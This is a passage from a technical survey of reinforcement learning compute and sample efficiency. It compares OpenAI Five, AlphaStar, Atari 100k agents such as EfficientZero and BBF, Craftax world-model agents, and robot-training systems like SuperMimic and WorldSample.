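An agent can learn a 20,000-step game from a single reward at the end because every finished game has a winner. When the agent plays itself, it sees a win and a loss each time, however badly both sides play, and its opponent improves at the same rate. It therefore never has to search for its first success, whereas random play needs a million attempts to open a 20-dial lock. Working out which of the 20,000 steps mattered is still difficult, and the shaped reward helps with this.

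Longer training could also replace a specific shaping reward. OpenAI had rewarded its one-on-one agent for creep blocking, which means slowing the advance of one's own creeps. A team member later left a two-on-two agent training over a holiday, and the agent learned creep blocking without that reward.

### AlphaStar's start from human games

StarCraft II is a one-on-one game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. Games last about ten minutes and involve thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. Changing strategy is the hard part for a learner. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it isn't rewarded for continuing.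 Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

DeepMind therefore began with 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. It summarized the player's strategy in each replay as *z*, which recorded the first 20 buildings and units and everything else the player built during the game. It trained a network to predict each human action from the game so far and, usually, *z*. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised the network's win rate against the game's elite built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

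Reinforcement learning then started from this network. The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. DeepMind also continued to use the human data. It penalized the agent when its action probabilities differed greatly from the imitation network's, and it gave AlphaStar's main agents a strategy *z* from a human game and, part of the time, extra rewards for following it. These extra rewards are a form of reward shaping.

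### League training

An agent that only plays itself can cycle through strategies, learning one that beats its last but loses to an older one. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this with a league of 12 agents that trained at the same time and regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and past players, and played more often against those that beat them. Three "main exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that beat the whole league. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

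After 44 days of training, AlphaStar's main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Much of the compute went to their opponents, since nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, which are trained to find weaknesses in other agents. In smaller tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

Each agent used 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), for a total of about 405,000 TPU-hours across the league. Converting this to operations depends on what counts as one TPU. A comment under *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* lowers an estimate of 2 × 10²³ operations to 6 × 10²², on the grounds that the estimate confused single chips with whole boards. But Vinyals and colleagues describe eight-core devices, which matches a board of four two-core chips and supports the higher figure. That figure assumes the hardware ran at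 about a third of its peak speed.

Half of each agent's TPUs chose actions and half updated the network. The updates therefore took roughly 10²³ operations, about 1.5 times as many as OpenAI Five's. This total covers 12 agents, compared with one for OpenAI Five, and excludes the training on replays.

### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human data in a reduced setup with one map, one race, no exploiters and 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0.

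| Agent or built-in opponent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Very easy built-in opponent | 418 |
| Elite built-in opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies *z* as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison. Starting from the imitation network raised its rating by 871 points, but reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating that imitation alone had achieved. Penalising the agent for departing from human play added another 380 points. This suggests that an agent that starts from human play can lose much of the benefit during reinforcement learning unless something preserves it. The strategies *z* added 140 points, but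 the test does not separate the effect of giving the agent a strategy from that of rewarding it for following one.

Ten billion steps is little training for an agent learning from scratch. Rerun passed that number after about 320 of its more than 54,000 iterations, although steps in the two games are not equivalent. The result shows that human data greatly reduced the experience needed, but not by what factor, because the agent without human data never caught up. It is also unclear whether that agent would have learned to play well with a hundred times more training.

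StarCraft II may also be harder to learn from scratch. In Dota 2, creeps attack the enemy base even if the heroes wander aimlessly, so most games will eventually produce a winner. A StarCraft II player is defeated only after losing all of their buildings, and two untrained agents may never destroy each other's. A draw gives zero reward, so the agent could learn little from such games.

### Comparing the two projects

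The Dota 2 project trained its agent from a random start with shaped rewards, while the StarCraft II project used imitation before reinforcement learning. The projects do not show which method saves more compute, because Berner and colleagues report no Dota 2 agent that started from human replays, and Vinyals and colleagues report no full-length StarCraft II run without them. OpenAI Five still relied on human knowledge, since experienced players chose its rewards and hand-written rules bought its items and controlled its courier.

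Neither project tested a world model. Vinyals and colleagues chose a model-free method partly to avoid planning with an inaccurate model. For Dota 2, running the game took about 30% of the money, so replacing it with a world model would have saved at most that much, even if the model cost nothing to run. Choosing actions and updating the network took another 60%, so a larger saving would have required the agent to learn from fewer steps in total, whether from the game or the model.

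The totals are also a poor basis for estimating how much compute other tasks need. OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units, while AlphaStar played the full game with limits on how fast it could act. Each project's main result comes from one large run that nobody repeated under identical conditions, though four identical small runs in Dota 2 differed by only about 2 rating points.

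Training Rerun showed that the order of changes can matter. The original agent first encountered an item called Divine Rapier late in training and handled it. Rerun had access to the item from the start and began to get worse as it used Divine Rapier, but kept improving when Berner and colleagues banned it.

Small tests could also be misleading. Early in training, an agent learning 80 heroes progressed only about 20% more slowly than one learning 17. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training its main agent with up to 25 heroes, its play with the new heroes did not improve fast enough to reach professional level before the match against OG. The tenfold saving from reward shaping in one-on-one play could be larger or smaller in the full game.

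## Atari games from two hours of play

The Atari 100k test gives an agent less than two hours of play to learn each game, whereas OpenAI Five trained on about 45,000 years of Dota 2. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test along with SimPLe, an agent that does most of its practice inside a learned model of the game. Model-free agents later matched the best world-model agents with the same amount of play, so the test is useful for examining what a world model contributes.

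### The test and its scores

The agent learns 26 Atari 2600 games, usually starting from scratch on each, and may take 100,000 steps per game. It repeats every action for four frames, so 100,000 steps last 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes at 60 frames a second. The conventional limit is 50 million steps, which *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) equates to about 39 days of play.

Kaiser and colleagues chose games where either SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong model-free agent, beat random play within 100,000 steps. The test therefore leaves out games where the first reward is very hard to find, so we can learn little from it about tasks like the silent 20-dial lock.

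Researchers put the games on a common scale with

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

A human-normalized score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a professional games tester with about two hours of practice. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so an agent with 370.6 points scores 12.8. Breakout alone would add 0.49 to that agent's mean over 26 games. Many researchers therefore prefer the median, or the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. *GDI* (2021) argues that the human baseline is far below the best players, so calling agents that score above 1 superhuman is misleading.

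### Practising inside a video predictor

SimPLe's world model is a network of about 74 million parameters that predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action. Four frames don't always determine what happens next. In Kung Fu Master, for example, they don't show which opponents will appear. The model therefore also samples a string of bits to select one possible future instead of blurring several together, as a simpler predictor would.

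In each of 15 rounds, the agent plays 6,400 real steps, trains the model on the frames it has collected, and then trains its policy inside the model with PPO. It takes 15.2 million imagined steps in total, about 150 for every real one. Because prediction errors compound, each imagined rollout starts from a real frame and lasts only 50 steps, and a value estimate replaces the rewards after that.

On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed over twice as many real steps to match SimPLe. But each imagined step took about 32 milliseconds on an Nvidia P100 graphics processor (GPU), while a step in the Atari emulator took about 0.4 milliseconds. At that rate, 15.2 million imagined steps take 135 GPU-hours, and one copy of the emulator could run 1.2 billion real steps in that time. In some games, PPO needed 10 million real steps to catch up with SimPLe. Even there, SimPLe ran one and a half imagined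 steps for each real step it saved, and each imagined step took 80 times as long.

A model-free agent soon matched this saving in experience. Rainbow stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argued in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that such a buffer acts as a perfect model of every state the agent has visited, so a learned model that only generates steps from those same states should not do better.

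A version of Rainbow with three changed settings made one update per step instead of one every four steps, started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and counted 20 steps of actual reward in its value targets instead of 3. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and finished about 25% higher. It replayed 3.2 million steps, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones. Kaiser and colleagues then improved SimPLe and reported a tie, with each agent ahead on 13 games.

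The theoretical argument doesn't fully apply to SimPLe, because its 50-step rollouts can reach states that aren't in any buffer. Van Hasselt and colleagues also expected a model to be useful for planning ahead from the current state, which the agent has usually never seen.

### MuZero's tree search

MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), plans in this way using a model with three parts. The first turns recent frames into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and outputs a policy for it. Because the model learns to predict only rewards, values and the choices of its search, it doesn't have to redraw the screen and can ignore scenery that doesn't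 affect play.

Before each move, MuZero runs 50 simulations in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows moves that have a high estimated value, that the policy gives a high probability, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new hidden state, it adds that state to the tree and uses the state's value to update the estimates along the path. MuZero then chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one, and trains its policy to match those frequencies.

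With 50 million steps per game, a version of MuZero that re-runs the search on old data reached a median score of 7.31 over 57 games, compared with 4.31 for the best model-free agent with a similar budget. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and its final score was much lower. This is fairly direct evidence that planning helps, but it comes from a single game.

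The advantage did not hold at two hours of play. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), MuZero reached a median score of 0.227 after 100,000 steps, while SPR, a model-free agent that learns to predict its own future hidden states, reached 0.415.

### EfficientZero's three additions

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero by adding three things to MuZero:

- **A consistency loss.** The hidden state that the model predicts for the next step must match the one the network computes from the actual next frame. A hidden state has hundreds of numbers to get right, so the model learns far more from each step than it would from the reward alone.
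- **A value prefix.** In Pong it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward on each one.
- **An off-policy correction.** Old recordings contain the rewards of a worse policy. The older the recording, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses, and a new search with the current policy estimates the rest.

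They then removed each addition in turn.

| Version, at 100,000 steps | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| EfficientZero without the off-policy correction | about 1.47 | about 0.84 |
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |

The consistency loss mattered most, and removing it lowered EfficientZero's median score by 0.75, out of a total gain of 0.86 over MuZero. The drops from removing each of the three additions sum to much more than the total gain, so the additions must depend on one another. Without the consistency loss, EfficientZero had a lower median but a higher mean than SPR, which uses a very similar loss and does no planning.

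The loss could help by giving the network better features or by making the search more accurate. Ye and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw frames from hidden states. It could roughly redraw frames from states predicted up to five steps ahead when the network was trained with the loss, but only the current frame otherwise. The search therefore probably had a much poorer model without the loss, but the test does not rule out that the loss also improves the features.

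### Transformers and diffusion models

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, returned to training a policy in imagination. Their agent, IRIS, uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), IRIS compresses each frame into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, along with the reward and whether the episode ends. IRIS reached a mean score of 1.046, but its median was only 0.289. It is also slow because it generates several tokens for every imagined frame.

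DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in several passes until a frame appears. Diffusion models capture visual detail well but struggle with long-term dependencies, according to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026). Detail can matter a great deal in these games. In Battle Zone, bullets are so small that they tended to vanish from SimPLe's predictions. EMERALD, a later transformer model, trains more efficiently than DIAMOND, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

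### BBF

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent that matched EfficientZero's performance. BBF learns Q-values from a replay buffer and makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN, the 2015 agent it derives from. Its network has 15 layers, each four times the standard width.

A network trained this heavily on little data tends to overfit its early experience. BBF therefore partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, setting the last layers to random values and moving the earlier ones halfway towards random values. BBF keeps the replay buffer intact, so the network can relearn from everything the agent has seen.

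Over the first 10,000 updates after each reset, BBF gradually shortens its value targets from 10 reward steps to 3, because longer targets speed up learning at first but are less accurate in the end. It also raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same updates. BBF keeps SPR's prediction loss, and removing that loss lowered its score substantially.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the larger network as BBF's most important feature, followed by the extra updates and the resets. But a larger network is not enough by itself. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of SR-SPR, the agent they based BBF on, its performance collapsed.

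### Scores and accelerator-hours

Most of the aggregate scores and hardware figures below come from Schwarzer and colleagues. The figure for SimPLe is calculated from its time per imagined step and excludes the training of its world model.

| Agent | World model | Mean | Median | IQM | Steps per game | Accelerator-hours per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Video predictor | 0.443 | 0.144 | — | 102,400 | about 135 (P100) |
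| Rainbow, tuned by van Hasselt and colleagues | None | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 100,000 | — |
| MuZero, run by Ye and colleagues | Hidden states, with search | 0.562 | 0.227 | — | 100,000 | — |
| MuZero with re-run searches, 57 games | Hidden states, with search | 21.689 | 7.311 | — | 50 million | 12 hours elapsed |
| EfficientZero | Hidden states, with search | 1.943 | 1.090 | 1.020 | 100,000 | 34 (4 GPUs for 8.5 hours, plus 512 processor cores) |
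| IRIS | Transformer | 1.046 | 0.289 | 0.501 | 100,000 | 84 (half an A100 for a week) |
| SR-SPR | None | 1.272 | 0.685 | 0.631 | 100,000 | 6 (a quarter of an A100 for 24 hours) |
| BBF | None | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 100,000 | 5 (half an A100 for 10 hours) |

An A100 is much faster than a P100, so the hours are not directly comparable. Schwarzer and colleagues also say BBF trains in about 6 hours on a single GPU. By either figure, BBF used roughly a sixth of EfficientZero's GPU-hours, and one processor core instead of 512.

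BBF's and EfficientZero's scores are too close to say which method is better. BBF has the higher mean and interquartile mean (IQM), while EfficientZero has the higher median and beat the human tester on 14 games, compared with 12 for BBF. EfficientZero's results also come from only three runs per game, compared with 50 for BBF.

### What saved the experience

DQN needed 50 million steps to reach a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on these games. EfficientZero and BBF came close to or exceeded each figure with 1/500 of the experience. BBF did so without planning or imagined rollouts, so neither is necessary to save this much experience.

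EfficientZero and BBF both learn to predict future hidden states and reuse their data heavily. EfficientZero makes 1.2 updates per step, but each uses a batch eight times as large as BBF's, so both agents go over their experience about equally often. EfficientZero's lead over MuZero is therefore weak evidence that planning helps, especially since all of Ye and colleagues' ablations kept the search.

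Extra updates explain only part of BBF's score. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, ran BBF with two updates per step and measured an IQM of 0.84, so going from two updates to eight adds about 0.2. At any given number of updates, BBF scored about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR because of its larger network and other changes. More updates can substitute for a world model only if the agent can keep learning from the same data without overfitting.

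BBF also makes fewer updates than DQN over a whole run, 800,000 against 12.5 million, although it makes many more per step. Each BBF update uses a much larger network, so the saving in operations is smaller than the roughly sixteenfold saving in updates.

Planning may still help in particular games. EfficientZero scored 25,558 in Asterix and 14,449 in Q*bert, while BBF scored 3,946 and 4,447. But BBF scored much higher in Kangaroo (6,615 to 724) and Frostbite (2,385 to 296). These gaps could also come from other differences between the agents.

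Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 29 Atari games outside the original 26. It again roughly matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the data, so its methods were not simply fitted to the first 26 games.

### Larger networks and models of many games

Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to improve BBF by widening its network from 39 million to 210 million parameters, but the IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72 and training took 14 times as many GPU-hours. Averaging the value estimates of five networks of the original size raised the IQM to 0.96 and took about 8 times as many GPU-hours as the original. Increasing the updates per step from two to eight takes only about 4 times the compute and appears to improve the score more, although that comparison combines runs from two research groups.

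World models also do not always improve with size. Kim trained a separate transformer for each game, with 6 million to 300 million parameters. Larger models predicted better than smaller ones in 12 games, worse in 6 and about as well in another 6. In Pong and Q*bert, predictions got worse as the models grew and then improved again at the largest sizes.

Kim then trained models on all 26 games at once, the largest with about 1.2 billion parameters. Once a model was big enough to fit its training data, making it bigger never made it worse in any game. A shared model could in principle spread its training compute (*C*_wm) over many tasks, as Yang proposed. However, the shared model was less accurate than a single-game model of the same size in the four games where Kim compared them. Kim trained policies only inside the single-game models.

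Those policies reached a median of 0.77 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert agent scores 1. The training data came from the same expert, which Kim trained with PPO for up to 100 million steps per game. Kim then recorded 100,000 steps of its play, with gradually fewer random moves. The world models therefore learned from an agent trained on up to a thousand times the Atari 100k budget, whereas SimPLe, EfficientZero and BBF had to discover good play within that budget.

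## Craftax and simulated robots

Newer simulators run thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor, which can cut the time per step from the Atari emulator's 0.4 milliseconds to a few microseconds. At that speed, a world model can save very little time unless it runs even faster.

### Ranking by steps and by the clock

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with two algorithms known for high sample efficiency. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a model-free method that reuses old steps from a replay buffer and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. TD-MPC2 learns a world model and plans with it before every action. It tries many short action sequences in the model, samples more like the best ones, and after a few rounds takes the first action of the resulting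 sequence.

The three algorithms trained on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve controlling simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker or a pendulum. Each algorithm ran with six random seeds on Nvidia A100 GPUs. PPO gathered experience from 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel, while SAC and TD-MPC2 used one copy each, as they usually do.

SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in considerably fewer environment steps than PPO. But PPO often took less elapsed time, most clearly in cheetah-run, where a two-legged body has to run fast, and finger-spin, where a finger has to keep an object turning. Finger-spin was also one of the tasks where PPO most clearly needed more steps than the other two.

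Hamed and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without an overall speed-up. Their elapsed-time curves highlight the best of the six runs, which makes an algorithm that succeeds only occasionally look more reliable than it is. Much of PPO's lead comes from the 2,048 copies. A simulator designed for thousands of copies leaves most of a GPU unused when it runs only one, so SAC and TD-MPC2 might catch up if they could use more. Researchers have made some progress in running SAC with more copies, but Hamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which TD-MPC2 became less stable as copies were added.

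A policy that will move to a real robot usually trains on many values of mass, friction and motor strength. Hamed and colleagues compared PPO with the other two methods at four levels of this variation and found no consistent advantage for any of the three. If the other two had coped badly, roboticists might still have preferred PPO.

### Training on a mixture of real and imagined steps

Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, is the oldest way to use a world model for training. The agent acts in the real environment, stores what happened and fits a model to it. It then picks states it has visited, uses the model to predict what would follow other actions, and trains on both the real and predicted steps.

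Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), from 2019, applies this scheme to SAC. Several networks learn to predict the next state and reward, and imagined steps make up about 95% of each training batch. MBPO also makes 20 updates per real step, compared with one for SAC.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested MBPO on two collections of tasks that use the same physics engine. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, it matched or beat SAC. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with the same settings, it learned more slowly than SAC or at the same pace, and on six of them it never improved on the random policy it started with. ALM, a Dyna-style agent built on a different model-free algorithm, also failed on those six tasks, but it learned well once the researchers removed the imagined steps.

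They then tried to repair MBPO.

| Remedy | Result in the DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's size, learning rate and training schedule | Lower prediction error, but no better policy |
| Replacing the learned model with the simulator, so that predictions are perfect | Some learning where there had been none, but no consistent gain over SAC on four of six tasks |
| Layer normalisation, which limits extreme value estimates | Less extreme estimates, but no consistent gain over SAC |
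| Resetting the world model every 20,000 steps | No change |
| Resetting the policy and value networks every 20,000 steps | Better than ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but worse than SAC with the same resets on most tasks |

The test with a perfect model suggests that prediction errors were only part of the problem. The imagined rollouts were one step long and started from stored states, so even a perfect model could add only the immediate result of a different action. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue similarly that a replay buffer already provides most of what such a model can. This reasoning does not explain why one-step rollouts worked so well in Gym.

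Barkley and Fridovich-Keil first called the gap between the two collections fundamental, but they revised this within months. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced much of the gap to two details of how MBPO trains its model. First, the networks predict the state and the reward together, so when the state has a much larger numerical scale, errors in the reward hardly affect the total error. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even when the real ones were much higher. Since most of the training data came from the model, the value estimates collapsed too. Second, the networks predict the change in state instead of the next state, which made their predictions on this task much less certain.

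Rescaling every target and directly predicting the next state fixed both faults. The repaired agent beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, and it still did well in Gym. The other two tasks both involve a one-legged hopper, on which MBPO had fallen short of SAC even when MBPO was given a perfect model.

These comparisons count environment steps. If updates take most of the compute, an agent that makes 20 updates per step to SAC's one has to learn from about a twentieth as many steps to match SAC's compute, not counting the compute used to train its model.

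Implementation can matter as much as the algorithm. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that their main experiment on the six failing tasks would have taken over 100 GPU-days with the original MBPO program. They rewrote the program in JAX, a library that compiles numerical programs for GPUs, and shortened the imagined rollouts to one step, which reduced the experiment to about 4 GPU-days, a 26-fold saving. Per environment step, the new program took about a fortieth as long as the original and a quarter as long as ALM. Published running times are therefore a poor guide to which method needs less compute, unless the programs are equally well optimised.

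### A million steps of Craftax

Craftax-classic is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and a fast, nearly identical copy of an older game, Crafter. The agent sees a small area around itself in a world that changes every episode, and it earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025), Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a world-model agent for Craftax-classic and limited it to a million steps.

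They started from an agent much like IRIS, with a transformer world model and a policy that PPO trains entirely in imagination, and made four changes:

- **Real steps.** The policy trains on real steps as well as imagined ones, as in Dyna. Imagined training begins only after 200,000 real steps, when the model has become fairly accurate.
- **Patches.** The agent divides each image into 81 squares and turns each into a token separately.
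- **A fixed vocabulary.** Whenever a square looks unlike any stored one, the agent adds it to a list and never changes it afterwards. The transformer therefore doesn't have to relearn what its tokens mean.
- **Parallel prediction.** The transformer predicts all 81 tokens of the next image at once instead of one after another.

Reward in the table is the percentage of the 22 achievements that an agent reaches in an average episode. The score is a type of geometric mean of the agent's success rates on the individual achievements, so it falls sharply if the agent almost never reaches some of them.

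| Agent | Reward | Score | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model agent before the changes | 31.9% | 5.0% | 560 |
| With real steps | 43.4% | 8.9% | 563 |
| With patches as well | 58.9% | 19.4% | 746 |
| With a fixed vocabulary as well | 65.0% | 25.6% | 1,328 |
| With parallel prediction as well | 67.4% | 27.9% | 759 |
| Model-free PPO agent with memory | 55.5% | 16.8% | 15 |
| DreamerV3, as published | 53.2% | 14.5% | — |
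| DreamerV3, run by Dedieu and colleagues | 47.2% | — | 2,100 |
| Human experts | 65.0% | 50.5% | — |

DreamerV3, an earlier world-model agent, trains its policy only in imagination. The published DreamerV3 and human results come from Crafter, so they may not match Craftax-classic exactly. In the final version of their work, Dedieu and colleagues raise the best agent's reward to 69.7%. That agent therefore earns more reward than the average human, but its lower score means that people reach the harder achievements far more reliably.

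The world model helped only under fairly narrow conditions. When Dedieu and colleagues removed the real steps from the policy's training, the reward fell to 55.0%, about the same as for the agent with no world model. Starting imagined training immediately, instead of after 200,000 steps, reduced it to 33.5%. The best agent also benefited from knowledge of the game, because its squares were 7 by 7 pixels, the size of the tiles from which the game draws its images. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the reward was 45.6%, well below the model-free agent's.

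The best agent, which used a world model, ran for 759 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about 101 GPU-hours. The model-free agent ran for 15 minutes on one A100. The world model raised the reward by 12 percentage points but used about 400 times as many GPU-hours, on faster GPUs. Based on the published settings, the best agent took about 25 million imagined steps, or 31 for each real step after the first 200,000.

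A model-free agent can instead take more real steps. In *Craftax*, the paper that introduced the game, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report that PPO reached about 90% of the maximum reward in a billion steps, which took under an hour on a single GPU. At the speed of Dedieu and colleagues' model-free agent, a billion steps would take over ten days, so the faster run must have used far less compute per step for its policy as well as for the game.

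By the break-even condition from the cost identity, the world model would break even here only if each real step took at least 100 times as long as it did. This estimate assumes that the model saved all 999 million steps separating the two runs. Each of those steps took at most 0.0036 milliseconds of GPU time, including the policy's updates, whereas the 101 GPU-hours spread over the same steps come to 0.36 milliseconds each. The true threshold is higher because PPO would have passed 67% long before the billionth step, so the world model saved fewer steps than assumed.

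Sample efficiency still matters when real steps are fast. In the full version of Craftax, which has more levels and achievements, the world-model agent reached only 5.4% of the maximum reward in a million steps, and the model-free agent reached 4.6%. An agent that learned much more from each step would also help where nobody can write a fast simulator. But in Craftax-classic, the quickest way to get a good policy was to run more steps in the real game.

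### A world model faster than the simulator

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao et al., 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. Its simulator, MuJoCo Warp, already runs thousands of robots at once on a GPU, so this looks like another case where a world model would not save compute.

But their world model was much faster than the simulator. MuJoCo Warp calculates four small physics steps for each action, while the network predicts their combined result directly. With 2,000 to 16,000 robots in parallel, the range used in practice, the network ran more than 10 times as fast. With 64,000 it ran 62 times as fast, because the simulator's speed had levelled off.

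The network is also differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in an action would affect everything that follows. PPO has to estimate this by trying many actions and comparing the returns. SuperMimic runs its policy through 32 imagined steps, adds an estimate of the last state's value, and works backwards through the network to find how each action should change. It matched PPO's best return in the same world model with about 64 times fewer imagined steps, but the saving in compute is smaller because working backwards takes extra operations.

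Liao and colleagues compared the full SuperMimic method with PPO in the simulator, using the same rewards, network sizes and 40 motion recordings. SuperMimic reached 82% of the maximum return in 1.2 hours on one GPU. PPO did not reach that level within 18 hours, finishing at 60% on one GPU, 70% on four and 72% on eight. SuperMimic was therefore at least 15 times as fast on a single GPU. The PPO runs used settings from an earlier project, and further tuning might have narrowed the gap.

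A second comparison shows a much larger saving in GPU-hours. SONIC, an earlier PPO-trained controller for the same kind of task, used 128 L40 GPUs for a week, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. SuperMimic surpassed SONIC's return after 3 hours on one H100, with roughly 7,200 times fewer GPU-hours. SuperMimic failed on 25 of 129,514 test movements, and SONIC failed on 179. Liao and colleagues claim only a saving of more than 1,000-fold, because the H100 is up to 5.5 times as fast on some operations and SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion data. The two projects also differ in software and design, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of what the world model contributed.

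In the break-even condition, an imagined step in SuperMimic takes less than a tenth of the compute of a real step, and SuperMimic probably needs far fewer imagined steps than PPO needs real ones. It can also spread the compute for its model over many movements, because they all use the same body. The model's prediction error stayed about the same as the motion library grew from 1 hour to 264 hours.

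The task suits this approach unusually well. The robot gets a reward at every step for staying close to the recording, so 32 steps contain plenty of information about how to improve. If the only reward came at the end of a long episode, the method would depend almost entirely on its value estimate, which it would first have to learn. The human recordings also specify what the robot should do at each moment. SuperMimic has so far trained only on flat ground, without objects to handle.

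### Robots in real time

A physical robot cannot be run as 2,048 parallel copies, and people often have to reset the scene or step in. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to get more from each attempt by a real robot arm. The world model is Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model pretrained on a large collection of recordings, which the team adapted to the arm. The system slightly changes a sequence of actions the arm has performed and generates a video of what would have happened. A second model judges whether the generated attempt succeeded. Generation runs alongside the robot, so the arm never waits for it.

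The experiments compared WorldSample with HIL-SERL, which trains only on real experience. Both started from 20 human demonstrations per task and allowed a person to intervene.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, WorldSample | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster button | 84% | 95% | 30 | 24 |
| Inserting a block | 63% | 95% | 60 | 30 |
| Picking out the right object | 66% | 95% | 75 | 50 |
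| Placing an object in a container | 55% | 84% | 110 | 100 |
| Moving a ring between pillars | 10% | 42% | 140 | 120 |
| Average | 56% | 82% | 83 | 64 |

With WorldSample, the average number of training steps fell by 59%, from 56,000 to 23,000, but elapsed time fell by only 23%. Each step therefore took nearly twice as long.

Imagined data could still harm the policy, so WorldSample limits it to 30% of each batch, uses less of it while the policy is uncertain, and balances imagined successes against failures. On the insertion task, success fell from 95% to 61% without the adjustment for uncertainty, and to 76% without the balancing. With neither, WorldSample reached 86% but took 69 minutes, longer than HIL-SERL. Another method, WMPO, optimised its policy inside the same world model without further practice on the robot. It averaged 69% success and took 547 minutes.

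Xue and colleagues call the 59% drop in steps a reduction in computational cost, but they do not report the compute used to adapt the video model and generate its videos. Moving a robot arm takes hardly any compute, so WorldSample almost certainly increased total compute. Applying the break-even condition therefore requires pricing a real step in time or money instead. Suppose the robot and its supervisor cost $60 an hour and a GPU costs $3 an hour. The 19 minutes saved on an average task are worth $19, and each GPU that runs for the full 64 minutes costs $3.20. The world model pays for itself if it needs no more than five extra GPUs, even without counting the value of the higher success rate.

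This calculation leaves out the pretraining of Cosmos-Predict2.5, which many other projects can share. The adaptation is harder to share, because Xue and colleagues tested WorldSample on one task at a time in a fairly fixed scene. Before adaptation, the video model predicted the robot's surroundings poorly, and the 20 demonstrations improved it only slightly. It became accurate after training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, so the robot still had to practise each task before the model was useful.

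## Diamonds in Minecraft

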